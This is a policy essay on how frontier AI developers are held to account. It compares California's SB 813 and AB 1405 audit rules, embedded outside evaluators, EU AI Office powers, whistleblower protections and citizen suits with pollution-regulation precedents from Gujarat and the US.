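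Earlier versions went much further. One version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let private bodies certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Krawiec's criticism of compliance programmes applies to this idea, because a certificate that reduces liability is worth buying even if it is weak evidence of safety. Legislators dropped the idea, and under the final law the fact that an audit took place is relevant in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

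Late amendments also removed a state commission and a plan for minimum safety standards, according to BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework".

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. From January 2029 it bars unregistered people from selling or conducting the AI audits it covers, and the state must let the public report misconduct by registered auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft extended that ban to 12 months after the audit, which would have done more to stop auditors from pleasing a future employer.

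BSA opposed SB 813 as premature, since methods of auditing AI are still developing and California had not decided which systems needed an audit. It also objected that the state could recognise auditors without requiring minimum experience or independent validation of their methods. That objection is persuasive, because a state designation could give a weak auditor credibility with customers and courts, but it is a reason for strict criteria, which the agency still has time to write. BSA would prefer companies to run their own risk programmes and impact assessments, which would leave outsiders relying on the companies' word.

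| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois from 2028 | California's SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund | The developer | The developer |
| Control over auditors | Certification | Certification, repeat measurements and pay for accuracy | Rules on competence and conflicts of interest | State designation, which the agency can withdraw |
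| What the auditor checks | Pollution, against legal limits | Pollution, against legal limits | Compliance with the Act | Risks, by methods the auditor proposes |

### Assessors inside the companies

Some developers have gone further than any of these laws require. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its own employees' and likened them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

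In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which study or test AI systems. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

People inside a company can find problems that its documents would never mention, as METR's David Rein did at Anthropic. They can also ask to see how a test was run and talk to the engineers who ran it, so a well-written summary is less likely to satisfy them.

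The comparison with bank examiners is too favourable to the companies, because examiners work for the government and have a legal right to enter, whereas AI assessors need an invitation. An assessor that wants to keep its access has some reason to be tactful, as Gujarat's auditors did. A company can also keep a subject out of scope, as OpenAI did in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

A law could make assessors less dependent on goodwill by giving them a right of access, requiring developers to disclose every redaction and delay, and letting assessors send the full report to a regulator. The EU's Code of Practice already recommends that evaluators get at least 20 business days with a model before its release.

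### Regulators who can check

A company has more reason to describe its tests accurately if officials might repeat them. If a company's answers to the EU's AI Office are insufficient, the office can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model and can request access to the source code, according to Lawfare. In the most serious cases, it can require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

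Using these powers early may matter more than imposing fines. The EU's Digital Services Act began to apply to very large online platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Lawfare reports that platforms began to take compliance more seriously. Lawfare does not measure the change, so this evidence is only suggestive. The AI Office also started early, sending its first information requests within weeks of gaining the power.

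The AI Office's unit for the riskiest models is small. It has fewer people to read developers' answers than the Commission's platform team, which also had years of experience in competition cases. Independent experts who could evaluate such models are even scarcer. A regulator without enough expertise may miss most of the problems in what it reads, as New York City's did when it reviewed hiring audits.

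California's Office of Emergency Services has neither the AI Office's powers nor a long history of supervising technology companies. It also has to compete with the developers for staff. One person who worked on *Trust but Verify*, the report by Singer and colleagues, has since joined the office, but another has joined Anthropic and an adviser on the report has joined OpenAI.

Regulators will probably find it easier to raise money than to hire people. Illinois will divide the cost of administering its law among large developers, and New York has a similar arrangement. If ten companies shared a $10 million budget equally, each would pay $1 million.

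### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell a regulator what to look for. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer can't punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about its activities if they have reasonable cause to believe those activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company.

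California's special protection for reporting a danger covers only staff responsible for safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. If a data-centre engineer with no responsibility for safety incidents noticed that someone had switched off the monitoring of an internal model, this protection would not cover her for reporting it.

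California protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government. But switching off the monitoring may not breach SB 53 unless the company promised in its framework to keep it on. So a vague framework leaves less for employees to report and for auditors to check.

Illinois goes somewhat further by amending its general whistleblower law to protect anyone who discloses a violation of the AI Act in good faith. The amendment does not specify who must receive the disclosure, so the protection may extend to employees who talk to journalists. In the EU, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have enforceable protection against retaliation, and the AI Office runs an online reporting tool.

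Illinois's special protection for whistleblowers may not cover assessors embedded in a company. It applies to employees responsible for dealing with safety incidents, but METR's staff at Anthropic work for METR. It is also hard to tell how well any of these protections work, because Illinois exempts whistleblowers' reports from its freedom of information law.

### Lawsuits by citizens

In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue a developer for penalties under the AI disclosure laws. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework but could not sue it under SB 53. The chemical right-to-know law lets anyone sue a plant that has failed to file. Citizen suits would let others enforce the duty to disclose when an attorney general is busy, short of experts or reluctant to confront a large local employer.

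Proposition 65 is the best evidence that private enforcement can change products, but it also led companies to put warnings on almost everything. AI developers might react just as defensively. If any citizen could sue them over a broken promise, their lawyers would remove as many promises as they could.

Legislators could avoid much of this by following the chemical law and limiting citizen suits to failures that are easy to prove, such as a missing transparency report or an unanswered question on a standard form. Only the attorney general could sue over whether testing was "appropriate".

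### When companies write their own plans

Frontier AI frameworks have a close precedent in the pollution prevention laws that 14 states adopted for factories in the 1990s. These laws required plants to study their own production, write a plan for reducing toxic chemicals and file public reports on their progress. They did not limit pollution or require any particular technology.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used Toxics Release Inventory data on about 31,000 plants to compare those covered by management-based regulations with those elsewhere. The covered plants reduced their releases by 30 per cent more, according to Stavins and Miller, who led the research project. They were also more likely to cut pollution at source, for example by replacing an ingredient. The comparison adjusted for differences between states in residents' environmental preferences and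 in other regulation, although such adjustments are never complete.

Planning can help even when the regulator doesn't know the right answer in advance, because managers know their own plants better than any official. When they have to look for reductions, they may find some that are cheap or even profitable. Yearly progress reports then let others compare a plant with its rivals.

Stavins and Miller's theoretical work suggests that required planning is most cost-effective when companies differ widely, the risk is hard to measure, its size is uncertain and the regulator would need a lot of information to write ordinary rules. Frontier AI meets all of these conditions. But planning effort must also lead to less risk, and frontier AI fits that condition less well. A factory saves money by wasting less solvent, while an AI developer that spends another month on testing may lose customers to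 a competitor.

The factories also wrote their plans under state law but reported their releases under federal law, so Bennear could check whether the plans had worked. The thresholds make reported releases an imperfect check, but nothing comparable exists for frontier frameworks. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also found that programmes that helped regulators monitor pollution could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports. The precedent therefore supports required planning combined with common measures and outside checks much more than it supports a framework on its own.

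### Cost, secrecy and security

Most of these remedies would cost large developers little. A $1 million audit would take less than 0.2 per cent of revenue at any company that Illinois requires to have one, but 5 per cent at a start-up with revenue of $20 million. That cost is a good reason to exempt small companies from yearly audits, but a weaker reason to exempt them from reporting a few standard figures, since a small laboratory can build a dangerous model. Under SB 813, California's agency must also accept audits done for similar purposes where practicable, which can spare companies from paying for the same work twice.

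Trade secrets and security are harder problems. Developers can give sensitive details to auditors and regulators and publish only a summary, but then the public has to trust the people who saw the rest. Each additional person with access is also someone a spy could bribe or hack. SB 813 requires the state to consider cybersecurity lapses when it decides whether to suspend an auditor.

These concerns justify keeping some information from the public, but not from the regulator. Illinois keeps the redacted parts of audit reports from its regulator, whereas the AI Office already receives unredacted Model Reports from the companies that signed the Code.

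### The case for binding standards

Even a perfect audit of a developer's framework would show only that the company had kept the promises it chose to make. Critics of disclosure therefore want rules on what developers may do. Evidence from Gujarat supports them in one respect, because accurate audits reduced pollution there in a state that already had legal limits and a regulator willing to shut plants down.

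Some American evidence points the same way. Stavins and Miller studied chlorine makers, which could use an older, dirtier process or a cleaner one. Plants that had to report to the TRI were no more likely to adopt the cleaner process or, if they used a dirtier one, to close. Regulation of industries that used chlorine, such as paper-making, sped the closure of dirtier plants by reducing demand for chlorine. The result comes from one unusual industry, but it resembles Bui's finding that conventional air rules explained much of the improvement at oil refineries.

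It is hard to decide what the standards should require, because nobody can yet set a limit on catastrophic risk the way Gujarat limits particles to 150 milligrams per cubic metre of boiler gas. A standard based on today's tests might soon be useless, and companies might treat it as all they had to do. Stavins and Miller see required planning as a fairly cheap way to make some progress while a government learns whether a stricter standard is worthwhile.

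That argument justifies waiting for a general safety threshold, but some rules do not need one. A state could forbid developers from running dangerous tests on systems connected to the internet, or require them to keep independent records of what their agents do. The Code of Practice already sets a minimum for security, which requires signatories to protect their models from outside attackers who do not work for a government and from insiders, and to count the model itself as a possible insider. The AI Office can also restrict or withdraw a model over a particular danger before anyone has agreed on a general limit, though it would still depend on disclosure to learn of the danger.
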